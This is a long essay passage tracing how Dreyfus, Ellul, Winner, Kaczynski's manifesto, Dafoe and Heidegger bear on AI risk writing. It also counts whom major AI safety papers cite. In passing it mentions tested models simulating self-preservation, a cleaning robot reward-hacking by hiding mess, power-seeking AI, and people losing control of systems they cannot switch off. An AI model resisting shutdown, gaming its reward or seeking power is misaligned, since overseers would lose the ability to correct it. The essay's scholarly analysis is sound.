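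Dreyfus stressed how much of this knowledge stays in the background. People share it but never list it, and they would not know where to start. A programmer who tries to write it down needs further facts to settle when each fact applies, and then more facts to settle when those apply. In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale gave programs a "script" for a restaurant visit, so that they could fill in things a story left out, such as the customer paying the bill. Dreyfus asked whether such a program knew things no programmer had thought to include, such as that the waitress walked forwards to the table, or that the customer put the food in his mouth and not in his ear.

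His other argument was about skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive. Beginners change gear at the speeds an instructor has given them. With practice, they start to listen to the engine. Experts change gear when it feels right and often can't say why. The brothers concluded that experts have stopped following rules altogether.

They aimed this at expert systems, commercial programs whose makers interviewed specialists and turned the answers into rules. They argued that an expert who has to give an interviewer rules falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had helped found two companies that sold AI software, was the best-known champion of these programs. In a 1983 book with the science writer Pamela McCorduck, he complained that American intellectuals "live in a dream world". Weizenbaum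 quoted the complaint when he reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books.

### What computers cannot do and what understanding is

Dreyfus made claims about what computers would fail to do, and a claim about what understanding is. They need separate verdicts.

Dreyfus's claims about computers' performance have held up badly. In 1965 he ridiculed existing chess programs, and two years later a program written at MIT beat him. He protested that he had only described existing programs and had never said that computers couldn't play chess. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion. Any current language model can correctly answer whether the waitress walked forward or backward, without any experience of restaurants.

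However, he was right about the method, since nobody gave computers common sense by writing it down as rules. The systems that acquired it learned from examples, and their developers can't state the rules the systems follow. In this respect the systems seem much like the Dreyfus brothers' expert driver. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, Dreyfus considered them more promising than rules, but he still suspected that a network would need something like a human body and human needs before it could generalise as people do. Networks turned out not to need these for conversation and programming, at least.

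Dreyfus claims that a thing can make sense only to someone who already lives in a world and for whom things matter. No test score refutes this, since on his view a machine could pass every test and still understand nothing. McCarthy found this kind of argument exasperating. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1988) asked whether one philosophical critic, Shanker, was asserting that some specific performance was impossible. This is a good question for Dreyfus's readers too. If they say yes, engineers can try to produce the performance, and if they say no, they need to explain what practical difference understanding makes.

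Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, answer that the difference appears in hallucination, a model's tendency to produce fluent falsehoods. Their argument is based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses a mechanism called self-attention to compute how strongly each token should influence its representation of the others. A token therefore gets its significance from its relations to other tokens, much as the hammer gets its significance from nails and boards. Ackermann and Emanuilov say this is why the models are so fluent.

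But tokens refer only to other tokens. People's understanding is also anchored in time, in mood and in what Heidegger called care, meaning that their own lives matter to them. Ackermann and Emanuilov call the model's network of meanings "flat" because it lacks these anchors. They conclude that hallucination is a permanent limit of the design, which better data can hide but not remove.

Most of Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence consists of examples. In one, a model is asked how Aristotle's philosophy was influenced by what he learned from Galileo, who lived some nineteen centuries after him. The model may accept the premise, although it often gives the right dates when asked for them directly. In another, a man spills coffee on a remote control and the television later won't turn on. Ackermann and Emanuilov write that a model "often fails" to connect the two events, but current models do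 so easily. They concede that the newest models are less likely to make the Galileo mistake, and they credit this to added checks that mask the underlying flaw. If every correct answer is attributed to such checks, no answer can count against the theory. Greenberger made much the same complaint about AI researchers in 1977.

They also argue that a transformer cannot abstain, because it must always produce another token. But "I don't know" is itself a series of tokens that developers can train a model to write. Ackermann and Emanuilov note that training has tended to reward complete answers and penalise hesitation. This explains many hallucinations well without relying on Heidegger.

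Finally, they tested twelve language models and found that long prompts led to simulated "self-preservation". This is to be expected of systems trained on the writing of people who don't want to die, so the result can't show that understanding requires a world. Dreyfus's claim about understanding may still be true, but these results give it little support.

### Two different arguments in Heidegger

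Everything Dreyfus took from Heidegger for these arguments comes from *Being and Time*. Writers on AI often confuse this material with the argument of "The Question Concerning Technology", Heidegger's later essay on enframing, and cite the essay as if it showed that machines can't think. The essay is about people and how the modern world looks to them, and it contains no argument about machine intelligence.

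Heidegger's argument about enframing does not depend on whether Dreyfus was right about machines. If engineers built a machine that understood a hammer as well as a carpenter does, Dreyfus would be wrong, but companies could still rent out the machine's understanding by the hour like any other resource. A hospital that thought of its patients only as beds to fill would be a case of enframing even if Dreyfus were right and no program ever got further than ELIZA.

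## 1954 to 2015: how Ellul's idea of autonomous technique reached AI risk writing

Ellul would have asked why the managers of a hospital that treats its patients as beds to fill measure occupancy, and whether they could stop if they wanted to. He thought that people in their position mostly couldn't. Writers on AI risk now make a similar argument, that AI laboratories find it hard to slow down while their rivals speed up. Ellul's argument reached them by several routes, one of which was through Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

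### Technique and its six characteristics

In the broadest sense, a technique is any consistent method of getting a particular result, such as striking a flint to make a spark. Ellul thought older societies kept their techniques in check. People used them in only a few areas of life, rarely tried to perfect them, and fitted them to customs that had nothing to do with efficiency.

Ellul argued that modern technique puts efficiency first in every field. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) goes through the six characteristics Ellul attributed to modern technique. All six apply to some part of AI development in 2026, though some fit much better than others.

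Ellul called the first characteristic of modern technique automatism. He argued that when people compare methods by measuring them, the result determines which one they adopt, and they no more choose it than they choose whether four is greater than three. A software firm looking for a model to do its programming can run several on the same hundred tasks. If one solves as many as the others at half the price, the firm has little to discuss. But someone chose those tasks, and if the firm had also measured how much its junior programmers were learning, it might have bought a different model or none.

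Self-augmentation means that technical solutions create technical problems, which people then solve with more technique. For example, AI agents write code faster than programmers can read it, so firms use other models to review the code, and then need a way to check those models. Heystee similarly explains image recognition and language processing as responses to the large amounts of data that earlier computers produced. He adds that Ellul would not attribute AI developments to curiosity or financial incentives. That is hard to believe of an industry that needs so much capital, since a laboratory that ran out of money would stop training models even if it still had technical problems to solve.

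Ellul used "monism" to mean that techniques form a whole, so people cannot keep the good parts and drop the bad. AI is a strong example, because a model that can find a security flaw for a company that wants to repair it can find the same flaw for a thief. Developers can train the model to refuse the thief, but it then has to determine who is asking.

Ellul's own example was weaker. He argued that nuclear research had to produce the bomb before it could produce electricity, but the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded. Its builders were working for the bomb project, so the war explains why the bomb came before nuclear electricity better than the physics does.

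Ellul argued that this whole came about through the linking of techniques. More productive machines required new methods of selling. Selling more goods brought people into cities, and cities required planning and mass entertainment to make them tolerable. A language model likewise depends on chip factories, mines, power stations and cooling systems, and engineers now use AI to help design the chips. Heystee expected mining, schooling and town planning to become dependent on AI in turn.

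Universalism means that technique spreads both to every country and into every part of life. A lawyer in Finland and a schoolteacher in Peru can consult the same AI model, and people use it for contracts, homework and letters of condolence.

Autonomy is the sum of the other five characteristics of technique. Ellul claimed that technical progress drives economic and political change but does not depend on it. He also claimed that technique has its own morality, in which only technical criteria count: "Technique tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitations." Whether to release a powerful AI model is a moral question, but laboratories now approach it largely by testing the model for dangerous capabilities and basing their precautions on the results. Ellul would have recognised this as turning a moral question into a measurement. Still, people decide which dangers to test for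 and how much danger is too much. If a test result can stop a release, the developers have accepted a limitation, contrary to Ellul's claim that technique accepts none.

Ellul's description of how techniques multiply and depend on one another holds up well, but his claim that nothing outside technique can limit it is false as he stated it. Most later writers who took up the idea have tried to replace it with a weaker claim.

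### Winner's version

American scholars were discussing Ellul before his main book appeared in English. In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* brought some two dozen experts to Santa Barbara, California, for a week-long meeting on technology's significance for human affairs. Ellul wrote a paper for the meeting, which *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis describes.

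The political theorist Langdon Winner was a student at Berkeley in December 1964 when a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall told the crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine. In the preface to *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner credits that speech with giving him his subject. By 1977 he was teaching at MIT, and Weizenbaum was one of the colleagues who commented on his manuscript.

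In his subtitle, Winner called "technics-out-of-control" a theme in political thought, and he asked what people could mean by it. He broke Ellul's sweeping claim into smaller ones that a reader can check. One is technological drift, in which people make many separate innovations and live with consequences that none of them intended. Another is reverse adaptation, in which people change their aims to suit the means they have. For example, a school that buys a program to mark essays may start setting the kind of essay that the program marks well. The program's abilities then influence what the pupils learn to write, even though nobody in the school has lost control of it.

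He was also impatient with his colleagues in social science, who would show that some technology had certain effects and then announce that mankind must decide whether to use it for good or evil. "Poor mankind", he wrote. Many reports on AI still end by saying that humanity must decide how to use it.

Winner thought people could do something about their dependence. He read Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as the story of a man whose real offence was abandoning the creature he had made. He proposed that people sometimes deliberately disconnect a technical system to find out how much they rely on it. A company could do this with its AI agents by switching them off for a week and recording what stopped working.

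### The passage about dependence

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician, had read *The Technological Society*. Over 17 years his bombs killed three people and injured 23. In 1995 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* jointly published his manifesto against industrial society, under duress, hoping he would stop. His brother recognised the ideas in it, which led to Kaczynski's arrest.

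In one passage of the manifesto, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. He expected people to drift into depending on the machines, without deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. As society grows more complicated, people let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and people cannot switch the machines off because "turning them off would amount to suicide". AI researchers now call a similar process gradual disempowerment.

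The manifesto's argument resembles Ellul's account of automatism, in which each choice of the better method is sensible and nobody chooses the outcome. The resemblance doesn't prove that it came from him, since Wiener and others had also warned about dependence on machines. The manifesto never mentions Ellul, so people who quoted the passage passed on something close to his argument without his name. Ellul himself rejected violence on Christian grounds.

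The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted a passage by Ted Kaczynski in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a mostly hopeful book about people merging with computers, and named its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a preprint and later showed it to friends to see how they reacted when they learned who wrote it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, and Joy thought he could easily have been the next target. Joy (2000) nevertheless wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us*, "I saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage."

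Joy took Kaczynski's passage to his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seems to have meant this as reassurance, but in the passage people lose control by getting used to gradual changes.

Most of Joy's article is about a different danger. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, so that a small group with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction. Giving up certain research, as Joy proposed, makes sense against that danger but does much less about dependence, which comes from using ordinary machines that work well. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. His view that technology could not be stopped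 was close to Ellul's, but unlike Ellul he was optimistic about it.

The passage appeared again in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), a technical paper arguing that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, introduces the passage by saying that Kaczynski murdered three people to get this warning in front of the public. He cites the manifesto itself, not Kurzweil or Joy, and the wording supports this, since his text reads "more and more of their decisions" while Joy's article has only "more of their decisions".

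However, Yampolskiy leaves out half of Kaczynski's argument. In that half, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite may then exterminate everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children, or look after them like pets. Readers who know only the extract could easily think that Kaczynski feared only the machines.

Yampolskiy puts the passage in a discussion of AI that shares human values. In his example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under the strictest control stops in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible one pulls over to the hard shoulder, and a better one guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. The last car doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. Each car acts more intelligently than the one before and leaves the passenger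 less in charge, which is a small-scale version of the drift Kaczynski describes.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that nobody can have complete control over a machine. If someone orders a machine to disobey, whatever it does both obeys and disobeys the order. This shows that no machine can follow every conceivable order, but it doesn't support the drift argument that people will come to depend on machines they can't switch off. That argument is about society, so it needs evidence about what people and institutions do.

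### Dafoe's mechanism

By the 1980s many historians and sociologists of technology had turned against Ellul's way of thinking. They called themselves constructivists and studied in detail how people settled on the design of a bicycle or an aeroplane. They found rival designs, dead ends and arguments, but no sign of technology as an abstract force. "Technological determinism", the view that technology follows its own path and largely dictates social change, became a term used mostly to dismiss other people's views.

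Allan Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell University in a department known for this approach. He published his reply in 2015 and explained it again in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. There he named Ellul, Winner and Mumford as the earlier writers who treated technology as a driving force. By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

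Dafoe did not dispute the constructivists' facts. He noticed that scholars usually found choice when they looked closely at a few people over a few years, and usually found patterns that no one had chosen when they looked at whole societies over centuries. He compared the determinist to someone who observes that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. Experts on wind and thrown rocks would be wrong to dismiss the observation just because nobody could yet say how the Moon pulls on water, though the observer would still owe them an explanation.

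Dafoe's explanation is military and economic competition. A historian had written that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone through, and Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage by using it. The group then has to adopt the technology too or lose resources to the rival.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the country did without firearms for some two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within about fifteen years the old order had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe likes the case because outside force so plainly ended a society's choice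 to do without a technology. He makes the history sound tidier than it was, since some Japanese gunsmiths kept working throughout the period. Still, the shoguns were able to hold back the technology for a long time because they ruled islands that were hard to invade.

Most competition is less visible. Governments and firms imagine losing to a rival and act before it happens, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes. That makes the theory harder to check, because the record looks the same whether a minister cites foreign competition because the threat is real or because it is a convenient reason for something she already wanted.

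AI may be especially hard for a country to refuse. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare it with electricity, which changed almost everything armies did rather than giving them one new weapon. They argue that such a technology favours armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the same field. If so, a government that wants a modern army has a reason to want AI throughout its economy.

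Ellul thought the pressure came from technique itself, through the search for the most efficient method, while Dafoe thought it came from competition between groups. If Dafoe is right, people can weaken the pressure by changing the terms on which the groups compete. On a strict reading of Ellul, nothing they change would weaken it.

### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows both how strong such selection can be and what an agreement could do about it. Suppose countries that adopt a technology produce 10% of the world's output at the start, and their output grows by 10% a year. Countries that abstain produce the other 90% and grow by 3%. After *t* years,

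adopters' output ÷ abstainers' output = (1/9) × (1.10/1.03)^*t*

Adopters and abstainers have equal output when (1.10/1.03)^*t* reaches 9, which takes about 33 years. Adopters have 90% of world output when it reaches 81, after about 67 years. This happens without conquest and without anyone changing their mind. The abstainers' output also grows, to more than two and a half times its starting level in 33 years, so they lose only their share of the world total. That loss hurts them if output buys armies, or if they must bid against richer countries for energy and land.

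Now suppose the countries sign a binding agreement. The results depend on what it says and who stays out.

| Agreement | Fast growers pass half of output after | and 90% after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 years | 67 years |
| Adopters accept limits that hold their growth to 5% | 114 years | 229 years |
| Everyone abstains except countries with 1% of output, which grow by 10% | 70 years | 103 years |
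| Everyone abstains and complies | never | never |

Extending an agreement to 99% of the world economy adds less than forty years if the remaining 1% is free to ignore it. To last permanently, the agreement must bring in the holdouts or remove their advantage, for example through trade restrictions that lower their growth to 3%. It is also easier to reach early, because the abstainers start with nine-tenths of the world's output to use as leverage over the others and have only half after 33 years.

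If everyone abstains, world output after 33 years is also a little over half of what it would otherwise have been, so many governments would want strong evidence of danger before they signed. Real countries are unlikely to keep abstaining for decades while they fall behind. Some would become adopters, and the adopters would then win sooner.

### Heystee's claim that technology is already out of control

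Heystee uses Ellul to argue against AI safety. Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, warn that a future AI may escape human control. Heystee replies that this has already happened, because society as a whole pursues efficiency instead of ends that people have chosen. Bostrom can at least discuss confining a dangerous machine, but Ellul's technique has no off switch or particular location, and people carry it out themselves when they do their jobs well.

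Heystee defines something as out of control if it behaves in a way "counter to human interests and/or purposes" and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. A nuclear arms race fits this definition well, but a vaccination schedule does not, because it serves the purpose that parents have in mind. The schedule is still technique in Ellul's sense, since doctors chose it by measuring which timing prevents the most disease.

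Heystee's account also falls short of his definition. He declines to call technique "rogue" because it doesn't oppose people. He says they contribute willingly, after an education that teaches them to want what technique can provide. That would show that technique is not subordinate to human purposes, which is a weaker claim than that it works against them. A river isn't subordinate to human purposes either, but people may still live well beside it.

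Heystee could answer that people's contentment proves nothing if their education produced it. But then he would need an independent account of their interests, and he doesn't give one.

He doesn't dismiss the danger of a rogue AI, and he leaves its likelihood to the experts. He also points out that the Center for AI Safety itself describes competitive pressure pushing developers to neglect safety. The two worries support each other much more than his argument suggests, because a society that can't reject an efficient method will have great trouble rejecting an efficient but dangerous AI system.

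### Two misreadings of Ellul

Heystee argues that technique, in Ellul's sense, exists only in what people and machines do. Many readers take it to mean machines, or a being with a will of its own. Ellul is partly to blame for the second reading, since he often wrote that technique demands, tolerates or refuses something. Heystee argues that Ellul didn't mean these sentences literally, so he rewrites many of them with people as the subject.

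In his later book on the technological system, Ellul warned readers not to "anthropologize the technologies". He said that the future in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*, where a computer rules a city, would never come true, and he also dismissed *2001*, with its murderous computer HAL. It is therefore a mistake to cite Ellul as predicting that machines would turn on their makers, though he may have been wrong to say "never".

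Dafoe partly repeats the misreading when he says that these older writers gave technology an agency of its own. His own theory is close to Ellul's without the personification. People also personify technology in ordinary speech. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a video that the US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Its title, "AI could wipe out the working class", makes AI the agent, although employers would be the ones dismissing workers.

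The other misreading is that Ellul was a fatalist, a charge that still comes up in the debate on AI. His account of how modern technique began is evidence against it. He thought it arose because five conditions happened to coincide around 1800, among them a growing population, a suitable economy and a malleable society. Heidegger, by contrast, saw a destiny thousands of years in the making.

In the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul also named three things that would prove his forecast wrong: a general war that destroyed technological society, a growing number of people who saw the threat and decided to assert their freedom, and an intervention by God. He was serious about the last, though readers who skip his theology tend to treat it as a flourish. Ellul was a Protestant who wrote as many books about faith as about society, and he meant *The Meaning of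 the City*, a study of the Bible, as a counterpart to his work on technique. He used theology to explain why people didn't have to go along with technique and so bring about the outcome he described in his sociology.

It also gave him an idea of human interests that doesn't depend on what people have learned to want, which Heystee lacks. For Ellul those interests lay in a freedom that comes from God, and he drew from this an ethic of "non-power", in which people choose not to do some of the things they can do. An engineer could follow it by refusing to build a system that she knows would work.

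Critics who call Ellul a fatalist have a point about politics. He hoped that enough people would become aware of technique's power over them, but he never explained how that awareness would protect them from competitors who lacked it. An engineer who refuses to build a system can keep her conscience clear while another firm builds it, and a country that abstains alone has the same problem.

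## 1993 to 2026: whom the main texts of AI safety and AI ethics cite

Ellul's argument reached AI safety mostly without credit to him, through Kaczynski's manifesto and then through Dafoe. Ellul may be an exception, or the same may be true of all six critics. Readers can check this in the reference lists of academic texts.

### The ancestors AI safety claims

AI safety researchers have a history of their own field, and it starts with fiction. Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale risks from AI in *TASRA*. They first name the English novelist Samuel Butler, who imagined in 1863 that machines would evolve past people, and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose 1920 play introduced the word "robot", and then three scientists.

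Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control eventually. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In the mid-1960s I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on German codes with Turing, argued that a machine better than every person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual task too. The machines it designed would design better ones still, and people might soon lose control of the process.

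Accounts of the field usually add Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. In a 1993 paper, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. His prediction was too early, but by much less than most people would have guessed in 1993.

All four trained as mathematicians. They worried about what a machine could do and what it would try to do. Except for Wiener, who also wrote about unemployment, they said little about the society around the machine.

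Wiener's 1960 article influenced both AI safety and AI ethics, the latter through Weizenbaum. AI safety researchers took from it the problem of giving a machine the right purpose, while Weizenbaum took the problem that people may understand a program too late to object to what it does. Jonas would have denied that a machine can be given a purpose, but Wiener's warning doesn't depend on the word "purpose".

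Turing also appears in this literature because of his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for papers on existential risk from AI, narrowed 233 results down to 81, and found that many of these referred to the test. They think it encourages writers to treat people and machines as rivals. Few of the papers dealt with infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies, which are close to what Ellul and Mumford wrote about. But Bareis and his co-authors are open critics of the existential risk debate, and they left out the books, blogs and preprints in which much of it takes place, so their sample represents academic journals better than it represents AI safety.

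### A count of six names

The count below covers three texts from AI safety and one from AI ethics. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) argues step by step that AI systems might seek power at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) surveys dangers ranging from terrorism to AI systems with goals of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people losing influence without any AI seizing power. The AI ethics text, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), criticises the race to build ever larger language models.

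The count includes a critic only if his surname appears among the authors in a text's reference list, not if the text merely mentions him. It covers the three safety lists in full, but the *Stochastic Parrots* list only from A to P, so it can't show whether that paper cites Weizenbaum. It also leaves out three of the best-known books on the subject, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), so it describes research papers better than the field as a whole.

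| Text | Entries | Anders | Ellul | Heidegger | Jonas | Mumford | Weizenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 147 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kulveit and colleagues | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues | 98 (A to P) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not counted |

The only entry that resembles a citation of Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, is in the reference list of Hendrycks and colleagues. It is a 2023 Belgian newspaper article in whose headline a widow blames her husband's death on his conversations with a different chatbot, also called Eliza.

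None of the 313 entries in the safety papers is to a work by the six critics, which rules out frequent citation but not occasional citation. If one entry in a hundred in such papers came from the six, a sample of 313 would contain none only about 4% of the time. If the rate were one in five hundred, it would contain none slightly more than half the time. These percentages are probably too low, because they treat entries as independent, and a writer who cites Ellul once is likely to cite him again.

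The three safety lists don't include Wiener, Turing, Good or Vinge either. AI safety researchers name their predecessors when they write the history of the field, but otherwise they mostly cite one another. No dated work in Carlsmith's list is older than 2008.

The other two lists do include some older works about technology and society, but none by the six critics. Hendrycks and colleagues cite ten items from before 1985, including the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), on why complicated systems fail, and a 1979 article by the psychologist Donald Campbell, who observed that a measure tends to become corrupt once people base decisions on it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, whose *The Gutenberg Galaxy* came out in 1962, two years before Ellul's main book appeared in English.

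A missing citation doesn't prove that an author has never heard of a work. Dafoe has discussed Ellul and Mumford in an interview, and Kulveit and colleagues cite his 2015 reply to critics of Ellul and Mumford's way of thinking. Writers may also reach the same idea independently. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems running power grids while people hand over more and more tasks and lose the skills to do them, until shutting the systems down may be impossible. Kaczynski's manifesto contains almost the same sequence. Hendrycks and colleagues may have met it in Joy's article or somewhere else, but it is simple enough that they could have thought of it themselves.

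Weizenbaum has had much more influence on AI ethics than the count suggests. Crawford (2022), in *Atlas of AI*, contrasts his objections with the views of Turing, the mathematician John von Neumann and the MIT professor Marvin Minsky, who called people "meat machines". According to New Politics' *AI as the Logic of Capitalist Domination*, the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, and the sociologist Alex Hanna draw on *Computer Power and Human Reason* in their later book about AI. The computer scientist Christiane Floyd says in *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* that his book set the standard for discussing whether people are like machines, though she was his friend.

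*Stochastic Parrots* makes a complaint similar to Weizenbaum's, that no human is responsible for a machine's output. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warn that a model's text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it".

The other five critics are harder to find in AI ethics. Shannon Vallor's *The AI Mirror* (2024) is one of the field's more philosophical books, and Lee (2025), reviewing it for *Critical Inquiry*, traces her argument to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who was writing about technology in the 1930s, before most of the six had begun to.

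### Hecker's dissertation

Kim Caspar Hecker had already noticed the gap in a 2018 Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*. Hecker surveyed books, papers, websites and newspaper articles by scholars of existential risk, the wider field from which much of AI safety grew, and found that they believed almost no one else studied their subject. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2017 that "only a small community of serious thinkers" had addressed such risks. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that recent years had produced "three serious books and one major paper".

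Hecker answers that Heidegger, Arendt and Anders were discussing the same development after 1945, people's new power to destroy themselves. They asked what that power did to human life and to the idea of human control. They mainly wanted to understand the danger, whereas existential risk scholars want to reduce it.

This shows that earlier writers shared Bostrom's concern, but not that they anticipated his research programme. He put asteroids, engineered diseases and AI into one category and asked which deserved the most effort, a ranking that Anders, writing about the bomb, had no reason to draw up. Hecker grants that the field's language, concepts and methods are partly new. Jonas's book on duties to future generations would have strengthened the case.

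Hecker also argues that existential risk scholars want to save humanity "based on a logic that cannot make sense of this concept", because they treat the future as a technical problem with a best solution, and technical reasoning can't explain why human beings matter. A doctor doesn't need a theory of humanity to save a patient, so this objection has less force where the danger is extinction. But the definition of existential risk also covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and nobody can say what counts as such a loss without some view of what people should become.

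Political scientists in turn neglected existential risk research. Hecker found only two references to it in their work, both in passing. Scholars who knew about Anders and could have told Bostrom were apparently not reading Bostrom's work.

### Why the critics are missing

Hecker's explanation is mostly practical. Existential risk scholars want to persuade governments and companies to act, and history and political theory are poorly suited to that. AI safety moved further toward practical work. Its first ideas came from philosophers, but, as Roytburg recounts, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned them into an agenda for engineers. The paper listed five problems and used a cleaning robot as its example.

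- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking.** It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- **Oversight.** It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away.
- **Exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electric socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean offices, and what it learned is dangerous in a factory.

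A researcher can design an experiment to study any of these problems. Ellul would have asked why everyone was buying cleaning robots and whether an office could still decide against one, and experiments on the robot would not answer those questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists methods that governments and companies use to manage AI risks. These come mostly from engineering and risk management, such as fishbone diagrams for tracing the causes of an accident. The report recommends several layers of safeguards, so that when one fails another may hold. It adds that these layers mainly help against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against systemic risks. Ellul and Mumford wrote about systemic risks.

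Training is another likely cause. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) attributes the field's narrow idea of safety to the dominance of software engineers and computer scientists, who naturally use their own concepts. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, say that computer science has had no culture of publishing assessments of the harm that new technologies might do. That is a fair description of the culture, but Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, published such an assessment in *Science* in 1972, and some of the most prominent people in AI reviewed his book. So although a background in computing can explain why a researcher has not read Heidegger, it doesn't explain the absence of Weizenbaum.

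Most philosophers in AI safety come from the analytic tradition, which is dominant in English-speaking universities and values explicit premises and arguments that readers can examine step by step. Carlsmith's paper, for example, divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The claims are that people will be able to build AI systems that plan strategically (65%), that they will have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use (40%), that some systems will seek power and do enormous damage (65%), that this power-seeking will grow until nearly everyone has permanently lost power (40%), and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

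0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He warned against putting much weight on the 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Ellul's claim that people adopt whichever method measures best would fit into this calculation as a reason to raise the 80% for incentives. But Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete fiercely to be first without racing to abandon safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market set a minimum for safety. This example challenges Ellul's thesis that technique accepts no limits. Heidegger's enframing has no place in a calculation of what is likely by 2070, because on his account it has already happened.

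Some readers may have decided that the critics give them nothing to act on. Hendrycks and colleagues end their chapter on rogue AI with proposals, including an off-switch shared by the main powers and legal liability for companies that rent out computing power. Heidegger offers officials no such proposals. Hecker shows that Heidegger saw even the wish to save the species as another expression of the will to master everything, so that any action makes matters worse.

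The complaint is unfair to some of the others. Weizenbaum named research he wanted his colleagues to give up, and Jonas gave a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against using AI where shutting it down would cause severe harm, such as in critical infrastructure. Weizenbaum had already given the reason for such advice in his account of the Pentagon's programs.

Language is a plausible reason for the missing citations only in Anders's case. Mumford and Weizenbaum wrote in English, and the main works of Ellul, Heidegger and Jonas had all appeared in English by 1984. Hecker had to translate some of the Anders passages in the dissertation, and the complete English version of Anders's first volume came after all four texts in the table. If English-language writers on AI and human extinction still don't cite Anders a few years from now, the lack of a translation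 will no longer explain it.

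## 1954 to 2026: Heidegger's enframing in criticism of data extraction and machine learning

The main AI safety papers do not cite Heidegger, but some critics of AI rely heavily on his essay on technology. They use it to object to companies treating people's words and habits as raw material, and to the way engineers build models from them. They also use it against AI safety, because Heidegger thought that trying harder to master technology was part of the problem. His word for that problem, enframing, is easy to misuse without the argument that leads to it.

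### From a silver chalice to a power plant

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger starts from two statements he expects everyone to accept, that technology is a means to an end and that it is something people do. He grants that both are correct, even of a jet aircraft or a radar station. But he thinks a correct statement can still miss what matters most about a thing, and that people who regard technology as neutral understand it least.

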